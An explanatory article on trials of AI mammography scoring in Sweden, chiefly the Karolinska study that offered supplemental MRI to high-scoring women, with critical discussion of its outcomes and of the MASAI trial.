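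Between April 2021 and April 2023, Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm ran the program on the mammograms of 59,354 women whom radiologists had not recalled. It placed 4,103 of them (6.9%) in the high-scoring group. The hospital invited 3,821, and 1,315 agreed to take part. The hospital randomly assigned 663 women to a single MRI scan and 652 to none. Of the women assigned to MRI, 90 did not attend and 14 could not have the scan for medical reasons, according to the participant chart in a report to the Swedish breast cancer association (Strand, 2026).

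The remaining 559 women had their scans, which led to 71 biopsies and revealed 36 cancers, or 64 per 1,000 scans (95% interval 47 to 88). The earlier Dutch DENSE trial, which offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, found 16.5 per 1,000.

This yield is good evidence that the program selects women in whom MRI will find cancers after a clear mammogram. It does not validate a five-year percentage, because the program gives none and the scans found cancers that already existed. Nor can it be used to calculate an AUC, because no low-scoring women had MRI. DENSE took place in another country with a different age range, so the fourfold difference may not be entirely due to the program.

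In a population of 8,101 women, doctors in Sweden would normally diagnose 57 cancers between screenings or at the next round. Salim and colleagues calculated that the 36 cancers equal 63% of that number. This is the share caught early only if all 36 would otherwise have been diagnosed by the next round, and some might have taken longer to appear or never caused harm. The researchers had to wait for results from the comparison group to learn whether the women benefited.

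### What happened after 27 months

The Lancet published that comparison on 30 November 2026. The main outcome was early detection failure, meaning a cancer diagnosed between screenings, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it, or roughly three women and 17 women. With so few cases, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from less than twofold to about twentyfold, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

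Hall says the lower rate is for women who had MRI. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, an article based on Karolinska's own announcement, says it is for women who were offered MRI. The distinction can matter, as it did in DENSE, where interval cancers fell by half among women invited to have MRI but by more than 80% among those who had the scan. Only the comparison by invitation fully preserves the random allocation.

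The definition of failure also seems to favour MRI, because it appears to leave out cancers that the MRI scan found, however advanced, but to count similar tumours found later in the other group. The scans found three cancers that had spread to lymph nodes, and about a quarter of the tumours measured 17 mm or more at surgery. If the definition had included those, the MRI group would probably have had more than three failures. Most of the reported benefit came from interval cancers, which fell by 19.4 per 1,000, and women presumably gain from having those found before they cause symptoms. It is still unknown whether fewer women will die of breast cancer or whether the scans are worth their cost.

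High-risk women who are screened with MRI may not live longer as a result. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) found that MRI detected more early-stage cancers than mammography in these women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer.

The trial group without MRI provides the best test of the program itself, because nobody changed these women's care in response to the score. Their failure rate was 26 per 1,000, compared with just under 3 per 1,000 among low-scoring women, who were outside the randomised part of the trial. Gudmundsson's article, whose totals differ slightly from the 2024 paper's, puts 4,555 of 59,810 women (7.6%) in the high-scoring group. If the high-scoring women who did not take part had the same failure rate as the trial group without MRI, high-scoring women would account for about four in ten of all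 failures.

The trial randomised only high-scoring women, so on its own it shows that MRI helped them but not that they were the right women to choose. The low-scoring group partly addresses this, because MRI could prevent at most 3 failures per 1,000 low-scoring women, whereas it appears to have prevented about 21 per 1,000 high-scoring women. This strongly supports using this program to select women, at least in a hospital like Karolinska. All the mammograms came from one model of Hologic machine, Swedish women attend screening every two years, and no regulator has approved the program. The result does not apply to Allix5 or Mirai, which may select different women.

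### Other trials of care directed by a score

The larger MASAI trial, also in Sweden, used an AI score from 1 to 10 to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

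HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ASCO Post gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, so the rates represent about 82 and 93 cancers. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11, and the trial's formal conclusion was only that AI-supported screening was not inferior. AusDoc's headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% therefore overstates the result.

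High-scoring mammograms in MASAI received more scrutiny, so comparing cancer rates between high and low scores would exaggerate the score's accuracy. The trial avoided this by comparing everyone in one trial group with everyone in the other. It tested whether a way of organising screening works. The score it used was for cancer that may already be visible, so the trial provides no evidence about five-year risks.

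A US study is now offering MRI to women with high Mirai scores and clear mammograms. The National Cancer Institute lists its main aim as estimating how many cancers the scans detect, and the result could be compared with the 64 cancers per 1,000 scans in Stockholm. The trial listing from Veeva, a software company, gives a planned enrollment of 400 women and no comparison group. Without one, the study cannot show whether MRI improves outcomes for women with high Mirai scores.
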